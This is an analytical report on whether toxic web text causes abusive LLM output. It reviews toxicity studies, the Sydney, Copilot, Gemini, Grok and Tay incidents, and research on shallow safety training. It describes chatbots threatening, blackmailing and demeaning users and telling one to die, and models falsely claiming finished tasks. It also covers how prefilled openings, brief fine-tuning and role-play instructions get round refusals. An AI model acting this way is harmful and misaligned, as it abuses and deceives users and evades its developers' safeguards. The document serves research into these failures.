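The toxicity of the prompt has a large effect in nearly every study. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of OPT-175B, Meta's open model of about GPT-3's size, on 10,000 of the same prompts. The more toxic the prompt, the more often OPT, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM produced a toxic continuation. *GLaM* (2021) reports the same pattern for another Google model, and reports that the human-written continuations did not show it. The human result is partly due to the dataset's design, since a toxic sentence split into prompt and continuation often has all its toxicity in one half.

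OPT was also more toxic than GPT-3 and PaLM overall. Its developers suspect the cause is unmoderated social media in its training data, which included a large collection of Reddit threads. They point out that OPT was also better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech, which would be expected if it had seen more of it. The explanation is plausible but untested. The three models differed in many ways besides their Reddit data, and OPT's developers wonder whether OpenAI's service added safety controls to GPT-3.

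*Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023) gives a cleaner comparison by testing one model with two different databases. The model, a RETRO with 1.5 billion parameters, looks up passages similar to the text so far and uses them as it writes. On the RealToxicityPrompts, 39 to 40% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in the sample when the model retrieved from its own pretraining corpus, compared with 35% when it retrieved from Wikipedia. The figure for an ordinary model without retrieval was 37%. The retrieved passages had an average toxicity of 0.177 when they came from the pretraining corpus and 0.132 when they came from Wikipedia. The weights and prompts were the same in both retrieval conditions, so the retrieved text must have caused the difference.

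The effect is four or five percentage points, far smaller than the effect of the prompt. With passages from the pretraining corpus, toxic prompts led to toxic text 76 to 77% of the time, and non-toxic prompts 29 to 30% of the time. Choosing the least toxic of the ten best-matching passages barely reduced toxicity, perhaps because the lower-ranked matches were less relevant to the prompt and so influenced the output less.

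### Do models amplify toxicity?

Xu, He and colleagues (2022) argue in *Leashing the Inner Demons* that language models write text that is more toxic than their training data. If they are right, the share of hostile pages on the web understates how toxic a model's output will be. They gave 5,000 prompts for short stories, such as "Write a happy story about a dog", to a larger GPT-2 and compared the results with 5,000 samples of WebText, its training data. The average toxicity score was roughly 0.21 for the stories and 0.133 for WebText.

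Their explanation is that GPT-2 spreads its probability more evenly over tokens than the training text does, so rare words, including offensive ones, come up too often. But their own results are evidence against this being the main cause. When they let the model choose only from the ten most likely tokens at each step, which removes the rare words altogether, the average score was still 0.216. When they allowed forty tokens, it was 0.209.

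A simpler explanation is that the model was writing stories, which have more villains, quarrels and murders than web pages in general. In the audit of BooksCorpus, 9.1% of sentences scored as toxic. To show that the model amplified toxicity, the researchers would have needed to compare its stories with stories people wrote from the same prompts.

Other measurements show no sign of amplification. Without a prompt, GPT-2 produced toxic text about 1.6% of the time, although 4.3% of the pages it was trained on were toxic. Whole pages and 20-token fragments are not strictly comparable, but amplification would produce the opposite difference. In the RETRO study, the model's continuations had an average toxicity of 0.146, compared with 0.177 for the passages it retrieved. Wang and colleagues do use the word "amplification", but they mean that toxic passages made the output more toxic, which can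 be true even if the output is less toxic than the passages.

### Newer base models and assistants

Mendu and colleagues tested six base models more recent than GPT-2 and OPT, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families. They took 10,376 passages from web pages, cut each one where they judged a toxic continuation most likely, and had each model write its single most probable continuation of each opening. GPT-4o labelled 26.7% of the continuations toxic. The rate was 76% for toxic openings and about 12% for the others.

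Both figures need careful interpretation. For toxic openings, GPT-4o judged the opening and the continuation together, so a model could continue harmlessly and still count as a failure. The definition of toxic is also broad. One output counted as toxic continues a passage about microwave ovens with the claim that manufacturers have no interest in studying the ovens' effects on health, which may be misinformation but isn't hostile. Hate and violence accounted for 3.7% of all outputs.

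Post-training lowers the rates considerably. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared base models with their assistant versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 20.3% for the base model and 2.6% for the assistant. On toxic prompts, it was 98.8% for the base model and 62.8% for the assistant. The paper defines this probability as an average score, but 98.8% is higher than the maximum score it reports, 0.84. The percentages are more likely to be the share of prompts with at least one toxic output, as in the older experiment.

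*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reported a toxic response rate of 39.5% for the same assistant on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements that disparage minorities without using slurs. The published rates for this model are 2.6%, 39.5% and 62.8%, depending mainly on the prompts, and none of them is a rate for ordinary use.

Later training can also push the rate back up. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that developers had trained further to reason step by step. On 1,200 toxic prompts, expected toxicity was 17.7% for the original assistants, 31.4% for models trained by reinforcement learning, and 41.9% for models trained on examples of written-out reasoning. Instructions forbidding toxic language lowered the last figure only to 40.9%. The reasoning models had the same pretraining as the assistants they came from, so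 a change in the share of toxic web text cannot explain the increase.

All of these are open models, most of them small and from 2024 or earlier. The rates for the strongest assistants of late 2026 could be very different.

### The corpus or the prompt?

Pretraining should make a model's output depend on both. The share of toxic text in a corpus is an average over different kinds of opening:

P(toxic) = P(hostile opening) × P(toxic | hostile opening) + P(ordinary opening) × P(toxic | ordinary opening)

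Suppose 2% of the threads in a corpus have hostile openings, and toxic text follows 40% of those openings and 1% of ordinary ones. The overall share is 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 1.8%. A model that had learned this corpus perfectly would write toxic text 1.8% of the time without a prompt, but 40% of the time after a hostile opening. If the developer deleted half of the threads with hostile openings, the rate without a prompt would fall to about 1.4%. The rate after a hostile opening would still be 40%, because toxic text would follow the same share of the hostile openings that remained.

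Real models follow this pattern fairly well. GPT-1, trained on the novels in BooksCorpus, was the most toxic of the five models in the 2020 experiment, both with and without prompts. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic pages, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 33% to 9% without a prompt, but only from 88% to 59% with a toxic prompt.

The evidence that the prompt affects toxic output is stronger than the evidence that the corpus does, because researchers can change the prompt without changing the model, whereas most comparisons between corpora also compare different models. The prompt's effect is also usually larger, so the share of toxic text found in a corpus audit should not be read as a forecast of how often a model will produce it. A corpus that is 2% toxic does not produce an assistant that abuses 2% of its users, because most users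 begin with an ordinary request, and ordinary requests in the corpus seldom lead to abuse.

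## What caused the best-known incidents, and how common is such behaviour in use?

The large language models behind the best-known incidents had all learned from web text, but so had rival models that behaved better. Web text therefore can't explain by itself why one assistant threatened people in a particular week. Other factors must have contributed, such as the conversation, the hidden instructions, later training or chance. Training on web text may still explain what form the misbehaviour took.

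### Sydney

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and could search the web. Its hidden instructions used the internal code name Sydney, and within days users had tricked it into revealing them. One of these users, Marvin von Hagen, posted the instructions on Twitter and later asked the chatbot what it thought of him. It found his post in a web search, called him a potential threat and wrote, "my rules are more important than not harming you". The chatbot also told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him.

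According to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), Microsoft's chatbot complained to Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, about news coverage of its mistakes, then called him ugly, short and overweight and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, it declared its love and told him that he didn't love his wife. Pollak (2026) points out in *All the demons hiding in your AIs… ranked!* that Roose had invited it to explore its "shadow self". He had therefore asked for something dark, although he hadn't asked for a declaration of love.

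In *The new Bing & Edge* (2023), a post about the first week of testing, Microsoft blamed the trouble on long sessions of 15 or more questions. It said the model could lose track of which question it was answering. The model also sometimes copied the tone of the person asking, but Microsoft said this took a lot of prompting, so most people would never see it. Microsoft soon limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its answer as one turn, and later raised the limits to 30 and 300.

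This explanation fits Roose's conversation well but von Hagen's less well, because the chatbot became hostile to von Hagen after a web search turned up his post about it. Another user reported that the chatbot became hostile when he showed it an Ars Technica article about its weaknesses, and Ars Technica independently confirmed the behaviour. So the hostility was repeatable in at least one situation, and text the model read during the conversation triggered it, not text from pretraining. Wang and colleagues' experiment with retrieved passages showed the same kind of influence on a smaller scale.

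Microsoft also underestimated how early the problem began. In November 2022, when the company was already testing the chatbot in India, a user complained on its support forum that "Sydney" was misbehaving, and posted an exchange in which the chatbot called the user "irrelevant and doomed". If that exchange is genuine, Microsoft had a report of the fault more than two months before the launch. But its later statement, *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* (2023), referred to "a handful of cases" and said that internal testing would not typically produce such long, intricate sessions.

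Pretraining is a plausible source for what Sydney wrote. Jealous lovers, blackmailers and resentful machines are common in fiction, and Marks and colleagues would expect a model to draw on such familiar characters. But pretraining doesn't explain when or how often Sydney behaved this way. OpenAI put GPT-4 into ChatGPT in March 2023, and no comparable wave of threats followed. If Sydney and ChatGPT shared most of their pretraining, the difference came from post-training, hidden instructions or the link to web search. Little is publicly known about how Microsoft trained Sydney, so outsiders can't say how much each contributed.

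Pollak quotes a commentator known as Janus, who proposed that the instructions created the character. A rule that Sydney may not disagree with the user, or may not discuss its emotions, suggests a speaker who needs restraining and may resent it, and a good predictor would continue the text in that character. This is plausible, and it would give pretraining a larger role, since a model would have to learn from human writing that people resent such rules. However, Microsoft appears to have added the rules about disagreement and sentience after the first incidents, so those rules can't have caused them.

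### Copilot and "intended use"

Microsoft later renamed the chatbot Copilot, and it was in the news again in February 2024. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* (2026) describes a prompt in which users complained that Copilot's new name was SupremacyAGI and that the law required them to worship it. Copilot played along, demanded obedience and threatened one user with torture and death. Microsoft called the prompt an exploit and blocked it within days. Because the prompt already contained the villain's role, its name and most of the story, the reply is weak evidence about how Copilot would respond to users who didn't send it.

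Two other cases from the same month are harder to dismiss. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) reports that a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked Copilot to leave out emojis because they caused "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised, used three more and then told the user that it didn't care whether they lived or died. Colin Fraser, a data scientist, asked Copilot whether he should end it all. It first told him that he had a lot to live for, but in the same reply it suggested that it might be wrong and that he might not be a valuable person, and it finished with a devil emoji.

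Microsoft replied that people had crafted the prompts to get around its safety systems, and that this was "not something people will experience when using the service as intended". Fraser denied using any trick. The disagreement affects the measured rate of abuse as well as the blame, because a company that counts every prompt that produces abuse as unintended use will find a rate of zero in intended use, whatever the model does. The SupremacyAGI prompt clearly falls outside normal use, but a question about suicide doesn't, because a service with millions of users will receive sincere ones.

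The emoji case also suggests how a small slip can grow. Understanding AI explains that once a model has written something out of character, it is more likely to do so again because that reply is now part of the text it has to continue. After the first emoji, Copilot's conversation contained a speaker who had ignored a plea about pain. In human writing, people who do that four times are often cruel, so a cruel line is likely to come next. On this account, the model learned in pretraining to continue such a slip with cruelty, but something else caused the slip itself. Nobody has published a test of this explanation on Copilot.

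### Gemini and the student

In November 2024, a graduate student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini for coursework about the problems of ageing adults. After a series of ordinary requests, Gemini replied to one with a short message addressed to "human" that called him a waste of time and resources and asked him to die. Google said the reply was nonsensical and violated its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones.

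Of the famous cases, this one best supports the argument from web text, because the student wasn't quarrelling with the model or asking it to play a part. The model's speech was fluent and coherent, so "nonsensical" is a poor description. It resembled the monologue of a murderous computer in a film, which suggests that pretraining supplied the material.

This doesn't show that the model had a general tendency to write such speeches. Google could have investigated by running the same conversation 10,000 times on the same version of Gemini. If only one run produced a similar speech, that would suggest the original was a rare random output, as with model A in the earlier example. Five thousand similar speeches would suggest that something in the conversation triggered them, as with model B, and Google could then have removed parts of the conversation until the behaviour stopped. Google explained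 the incident briefly but didn't identify a cause.

### Grok's two episodes

One version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's hidden instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Pretraining explains very little of this incident, because any model that follows instructions might have done the same, and the behaviour stopped when xAI removed the change.

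In the second episode, on July 8, 2025, the bot on X posted antisemitic comments, praise of Hitler and graphic descriptions of rape. xAI again blamed a change to the text that the bot received before each post. The change added instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, not to defer to mainstream authority or media, and to "keep it engaging". According to xAI, it also made the bot liable to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

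The behaviour grew over about 16 hours. Aric Floyd, a YouTuber quoted by Understanding AI, said that Grok was inconsistent at first, praising Hitler when users baited it and condemning him in follow-up answers. The praise attracted more attention, and the bot could read current posts on X. When a user asked whether it would rather be called MechaHitler or GigaJew, it chose MechaHitler. That answer spread, and the bot then used the name in other conversations. Understanding AI considers it plausible that this feedback loop pushed the bot towards an increasingly toxic character. The Grok chatbot on xAI's own website, which had no feedback from X, showed no similar change.

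The website's version of Grok also came from xAI, which said that the underlying language model was not at fault. If the two versions used the same model, their pretraining was identical, so the instructions and the posts must account for the difference. As in the toxicity experiments, changing the preceding text changed the output a great deal.

But none of the added lines quoted above mentions Hitler. Instructions to be blunt and sceptical of the media could have made Grok write like a grumpy newspaper columnist. Since it wrote like a neo-Nazi instead, it must have learned to associate that way of talking with that sort of speaker. Web text is a likely source, because people who say they aren't afraid to offend sometimes then write something bigoted. The posts from X could also have supplied the association at the time. To separate the two explanations, xAI would need to run Grok with the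 July instructions and no posts, and then with only harmless posts.

### Tay and the goblins

Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, often appears in the same lists as Sydney and Grok. Microsoft released it on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and designed it to write like a 19-year-old American girl and learn from the people who talked to it. Users sent it racist and sexist messages, and it began to produce its own. Many of the worst tweets came from a function that repeated whatever a user typed after "repeat after me", but others, including a claim that the Holocaust "was made up", did not. Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack by some of its users.

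Tay came before large language models, so it is poor evidence about how pretraining on web text affects them. It does show that a program can pick up abuse after release. The July version of Grok also picked up abuse after release, but its weights did not need to change, because the hostile posts were in the text it was continuing.

The case with the best evidence of a cause is much less alarming. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger still with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI examined where the mentions were appearing.

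They were concentrated in one optional style. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. (Pollak gives the first figure as a share of users, but OpenAI's post gives it as a share of responses.) The number of mentions per response was therefore far higher in the Nerdy style than in the others:

(0.667 / 0.025) ÷ (0.333 / 0.975) ≈ 78

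OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. As training went on, creature words became more common in answers given with the Nerdy instructions, and by nearly the same proportion in answers given without them. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and the company reused model-written answers as examples for later training. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

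OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never had the personality but mentioned them even more, because its training had started before anyone found the cause. The company removed the reward and filtered creature words from training data. In the meantime, it instructed GPT-5.5 in its coding tool to avoid mentioning the creatures.

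In the post, OpenAI doesn't report retraining the same model without the reward, which would have been the most direct test. Still, the concentration of goblin mentions in one style and the direct comparison of rewards make a strong case that the reward caused them. Post-training made the models bring up goblins, which they had learned about from web text. Pollak groups the goblins with Sydney as "attractors", stable patterns that models fall into and that resist suppression, though he admits to using the term broadly. This grouping can obscure that OpenAI found a specific reward behind the goblins, while nobody has published anything comparable for Sydney.

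### The parking disputes

News stories in April 2026 reported that ChatGPT would answer abuse with abuse. The stories were based on *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (Tantucci and Culpeper, 2026), a study by two linguists at Lancaster University. They transcribed five real arguments over parking from YouTube. For each turn, they gave ChatGPT the context and the argument up to that point, and asked for the most plausible response by one named speaker to another. They also asked ChatGPT to explain its choices. At some points ChatGPT asked them to confirm that the work was academic and not meant to cause harm.

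The linguists gave every turn a score for impoliteness:

2 × (impolite constructions) + (impolite words) + (use of "you") + (scaled length)

A bare "No" scored −1.3 for impoliteness, while a long reproach telling a woman that her mouth was disgusting and that she should be ashamed scored 9.5. ChatGPT's lines were on average about half a point less impolite than the human ones. It swore less, but about 27% of its turns used sarcasm or another indirect form of rudeness, compared with 9% of the human turns.

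Its lines did become ruder as the arguments went on, by an estimated 0.08 points per turn, and eventually included swearing and a threat to scratch someone's car with a key. At that rate a rise of one point takes 12 or 13 turns, though the paper says 15. The paper gives the estimate's range as 0.1 to 0.14, which can't be right because it doesn't include 0.08. If the lower limit should be 0.01, the same rise could take as many as 100 turns. The paper doesn't give the share of replies that contained a threat.

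ChatGPT was predicting what an angry driver would say, and angry drivers swear. In one dispute, it predicted that a woman who joined the argument would tell someone to get a grip, when she had politely asked him to move. Its explanations were analytical, setting out whether a speaker would escalate or justify himself. Each prompt included the real argument so far, so ChatGPT's predictions could have become ruder simply because the argument did. The paper instead concludes that the conversation progressively overrode the model's safeguards. To test that, the linguists would have had to insult ChatGPT directly and measure how it answered as itself.

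Publicity about the study claimed more than the experiment showed. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* (2026) said that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". OpenAI told Euronews (2026) that the study had used GPT-4o, which is no longer available. The OECD's *ChatGPT Escalates to Abusive Language in Hostile Conversations, Study Finds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the finding as a hazard because the study describes no actual harm. The study is good evidence that post-training left GPT-4o able to write realistic abuse when the preceding text was abusive, but it does not estimate how often ChatGPT abused its users.

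### Sydney as training data

Incidents can also become training data. Journalists and users published thousands of words about Sydney in 2023, often with long quotations. Some of these pages end up in new pretraining corpora, and models trained on them can learn how Sydney talks. *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, argues that this makes Sydney as available to later models as any other well-known character. The essay also describes a faster route, in which a chatbot with web search finds the reports and imitates them without new training.

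The best example comes from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released in July 2024. On August 2, a Twitter user called xlr8harder showed that the base version could write as Sydney, including a rant about Kevin Roose. Because the base version isn't trained to act as an assistant, an opening that suggests Sydney is speaking is enough to make it write this way.

The essay's explanation is very likely right, since the model could hardly have guessed that Sydney had a grievance against Roose. It is still an inference from the output. Meta has not released the training corpus, so outsiders can't count the pages about Sydney or check whether they include full transcripts. The essay also predicted that Llama 4 would imitate Sydney better, because it could learn from images and many of the original conversations survive as screenshots. Testing that would require giving both base models the same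 prompts and comparing the results.

Roose noticed that some ordinary chatbots responded to his name with hostility. Longreads (2024) quotes him as writing that AI systems had learned to associate his name with the end of a prominent chatbot, and so "saw me as a threat". The association is plausible, but some of those chatbots may have found the articles through a web search, in which case they did not need to learn it in pretraining. According to Pollak, Janus made the more worrying suggestion that later models might learn from the episode both to resemble Sydney and to hide the resemblance. The Llama example supports only the claim about resemblance, and only for a base model with a suitable prompt.

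Copilot's threats in 2024 reminded many users of Sydney, and the essay lists them as a possible result of the published conversations. But the threats may simply have come from the original model, which Microsoft apparently kept available through Copilot's Creative Mode until August 2024.

Reports about Sydney cannot explain the first Sydney's behaviour, because its model was trained before they existed. They can make it easier for later models to imitate Sydney. If Sydney reappears in a later model, that is weaker evidence of a natural tendency, because the model may be copying a famous case. For the same reason, similar threats from several models would not be independent evidence of such a tendency.

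### How often it happens in ordinary use

None of the accounts of these incidents gives a rate of hostile replies. The closest figures from Microsoft are in its post on the first chat limits, which said that about 1% of Bing chats had 50 or more messages and that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. The 1% counts all chats of that length, whether hostile or friendly. It also omits shorter chats in which trouble could have started, since 50 messages are about 25 questions with their answers and Microsoft's other post said that trouble could start at 15 questions.

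Suppose that Bing had a million chats, that 1% were long and that one in 100 of the long ones turned hostile. There would be 100 hostile chats, or one in 10,000 overall. Among long chats, the rate would be 100 times as high. Microsoft could therefore have been right to call the problem very rare, even if a reporter who always tested chatbots for two hours was right to call it fairly common.

Microsoft also reported that 71% of the ratings on Bing's AI answers were a thumbs up. People can mark down an answer for a factual error, such as a wrong football score, so the remaining 29% doesn't measure how often Bing was hostile.

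Developers have published rates for some other kinds of bad conduct. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported deception in 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, down from 4.8% for an earlier model, o3. Deception included claiming to have finished a task that the model had not done. In January 2026 Anthropic researchers reported that, of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion.

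These rates are much higher than "a handful of cases" would suggest, but they measure different things. An assistant that falsely reports that its code works is deceptive without being hostile, and one that confirms a delusion may be warm and encouraging. Counting these together with threats and insults would make disturbing behaviour look fairly common and would hide that none of these figures gives a rate for the most shocking kind. The figures also don't show what causes the behaviour. The drop from 4.8% to 2.1% came with a new model, whose pretraining and post-training may both have differed.

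The simulation by Williams and colleagues is the best method so far for estimating how common such behaviour is, but a one-in-a-million threat would be far too rare for it to detect. To find one, a developer would need a much larger sample or a way to focus on the riskiest conversations.

For most of the incidents, the basic figures needed to estimate how common the behaviour was are missing. Microsoft has not said how many of its early Bing chats passed 15 questions, or how many of those turned hostile. Google has not said how often Gemini produced anything like its message to the student. For Grok, an estimate would require the number of posts the bot wrote during the 16 hours and the share that were antisemitic. OpenAI's detailed post gives the rise in mentions of goblins as a percentage but doesn't state the starting rate, so a 175% increase could mean going from four mentions per million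 responses to 11, or from four per thousand to 11. For Tay, the total of 96,000 tweets is public, but there is no reliable count of the offensive ones.

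## Does later training remove what the web taught or only make it less likely?

Ordinary users rarely see an assistant write anything like the worst pages in its pretraining data. Post-training may have erased the ability to write that way, or it may only have made such writing unlikely, in which case an unusual conversation or some further training might still bring it out.

### Accounts of what post-training does

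Janus set out the simulator view in a September 2022 essay. As Astral Codex Ten explains it, a language model determines how a text unfolds much as the laws of physics determine how events unfold, without having any stake in what happens. Darth Vader can have goals when he appears in the text, but the model that writes his lines doesn't share them. After post-training, the model nearly always writes as a helpful assistant, but this account doesn't imply that the other characters are gone.

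Marks and colleagues developed this idea into the persona selection model in February 2026. They add that post-training refines the chosen character using traits of the people and machines in the pretraining text, and that those traits then best predict what the assistant will do. They expect training to reuse old characters because that is easier than building a new agent from scratch. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises a less flattering version by the writer Nostalgebraist, in which developers never defined the assistant coherently, so patterns from pretraining and post-training fill the gaps in a fictional character.

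In the strong version of the shoggoth image, an alien agent plays the assistant for reasons of its own. Marks and colleagues also describe a middle position, the "router", in which post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up, which would deceive users even though neither character lied.

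Post-training might also form dispositions that no character in the pretraining text had. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out privately that this was correct, answered "No", then apologised and said yes. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple arithmetic questions. They think the model was trying to portray a consistent assistant and failing. But people on web forums seldom contradict themselves like this, so the habit probably came from later training.

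The accounts differ most in what they predict for situations unlike those in post-training:

| Account | What post-training does | What to expect in an unfamiliar situation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Makes one character much more likely | Whichever character best fits the text so far |
| Persona selection | Selects and refines the Assistant | Conduct that fits the Assistant's traits, or a slip into another familiar character |
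| Router | Adds a rule for choosing characters | Replies that each sound like a character, though the rule may choose a bad one |
| Masked alien | Teaches an agent to play the Assistant | Possibly the agent's own goals, which may look like nobody's |
| New dispositions | Forms habits that earned rewards | The same habits, even where they make no sense |

The known incidents fit several rows. Sydney and MechaHitler resembled familiar characters, as the first two accounts predict. OpenAI's goblins fit the last row better, because a reward for one style of writing spread a verbal habit to other styles. None of the incidents clearly showed an alien goal, but this doesn't rule one out, because an agent could hide it.

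### Why unlikely isn't the same as gone

Some researchers treat post-training as evidence about who is speaking. Each example conversation makes characters who would have written it more probable and the others less so. If the examples are independent, the odds of a hostile speaker are

odds after training = odds before training × (P(example | hostile) ÷ P(example | helpful))ⁿ

where n is the number of examples. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 100, and each example is half as likely to come from a hostile speaker as from a helpful one. After 20 examples the odds are about 1 to 100 million. A developer who tested 10,000 ordinary prompts would almost certainly see no hostility, and could easily conclude that the training had removed it.

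The same arithmetic can raise the odds during a conversation. If each of six features of the text so far is ten times as likely with a hostile speaker as without one, the odds of a hostile speaker rise by a factor of a million, to about 1 to 100. On this account, training multiplies the odds by a positive number, so it can make the hostile speaker as improbable as the developer likes. It can't remove the hostile speaker, because that would require odds of zero, which no conversation could raise.

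But behaviour that is still recoverable can be rare in use. If one conversation in a million has all six features, and 1% of those turn hostile, that is one hostile case per 100 million conversations. A researcher who deliberately supplies the features will still find the behaviour in an afternoon, so a low rate in use doesn't show that later training removed it.

Marks and colleagues think this view of training as pure evidence is somewhat too strong. But it does explain why, in the toxicity experiments, the same assistant could rarely produce toxic text overall and still be strongly affected by the prompt.

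### The first words of a reply

Refusals provide the most specific evidence that safety training leaves older behaviour in place. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave assistants 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and an assistant version of Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

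The researchers then tested the base versions, which had no safety training. Base Llama complied harmfully with 68.6% of the requests and base Gemma with 85.4%. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Both models had learned in pretraining that a person who begins by declining usually goes on declining. So they had learned from the web how to refuse as well as how to comply, and safety training could get most of its effect by making the opening words of a refusal more likely.

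To see whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each assistant with its base model, one token at a time, as they read through harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q:

D = Σ p log(p / q)

In both model families, the assistant's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the two models' predictions were close, and the assistant became much more likely to continue the answer. For example, suppose the assistant gives a refusing first word a probability of 0.96 and the base model gives it 0.05. If we group all other words together, the divergence is about 2.7. If the two models give some later word probabilities of 0.52 and 0.50, the divergence is under 0.001.

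The way developers train assistants helps explain this. People who write example replies don't normally start helping with a crime and then stop, so the model sees few examples of recovery. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model itself writes, so once nearly every reply to a harmful request opens with a refusal, the model gets almost no practice at stopping after a bad start. The protection was also easy to lose. Very brief further training on harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed the first few tokens of its replies most.

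These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and failing to refuse a request is different from being hostile unprompted. Still, the finding suggests how an assistant could be polite in nearly every conversation yet get steadily worse after one bad sentence, as Copilot did after its first emoji.

Safety training can be made less shallow. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, its predictions differed from the original model's further into the reply, and it often resisted common attacks better. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow, but it also examines a model that writes an assessment of the request before deciding how to answer. Training changed that model's predictions throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, and hardly at all afterwards. Changes before the decision are more useful,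 but the answer still depends heavily on the decision being right.

A model's internal activity can also contain information that its words don't show. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took replies that were already harmful and inserted, partway through, the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn. The activity at that marker separated harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the replies got longer, while the activity at the last ordinary word gave a much weaker signal. So the trained models still distinguished harmful text from harmless text after the first sentence, even when they went on writing harmful text.

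### How firmly the assistant stays in character

The findings about first words concern single replies, while *The Assistant Axis* measures how far a model moves from its usual character over a whole conversation. The researchers had three open assistants, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. In each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 replies. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over the replies in each role, then did the same for replies in its normal manner. The difference between the normal average and the average of all the roles is a direction in the network that they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it indicates how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

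The direction seems to come largely from pretraining. When the researchers pushed the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along it and had them complete the words "My job is to", the models more often described therapists, consultants and similar helpers, and less often gave a religious purpose. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly reports that simple classifiers could detect emotional content in the internal activity of both base models and their assistant versions, so post-training had rearranged these representations without creating them. Both results suggest that later training selects from what the model has already learned rather than building something new, but like the persona vectors, they concern what a model can represent and not what it usually does.

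To study drift, the researchers had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three assistants stayed close to their normal position when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one of these, the simulated user mentioned that relatives were worried, and Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

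The latest user message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in the assistant's position (R² = 0.53 to 0.77), but only about 10% of the variation in its change from the previous reply. Drift therefore seems to persist little on its own, but a conversation that keeps returning to the same subject will keep the model away from its usual character. Changing the subject can help. After Qwen had agreed to play a criminal, a run of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to its normal range, and it then refused the next harmful question about half the time.

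Moving away from the Assistant didn't always lead to harmful answers. Qwen moved about equally far when playing an angel as when playing a demon, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon. Across 2,750 opening exchanges, each followed by 440 harmful questions, distance from the Assistant correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). Models close to the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

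The choice of character had a much larger effect than ordinary drift. The three assistants gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of harmful questions when they received the question alone, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% when they were also told to play a character likely to comply. Without the second measurement, the low rates could have been mistaken for evidence that later training had removed what the web taught. These results don't show how often users give such instructions.

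The researchers also set a minimum level for activity along the axis. Whenever activity fell below that level, they raised it back to the minimum and changed nothing else. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers under hostile roles by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. Because the original rate was 65% or more, over a quarter of the answers were still harmful, so either the axis captures only part of what makes an assistant safe or the minimum was too low.

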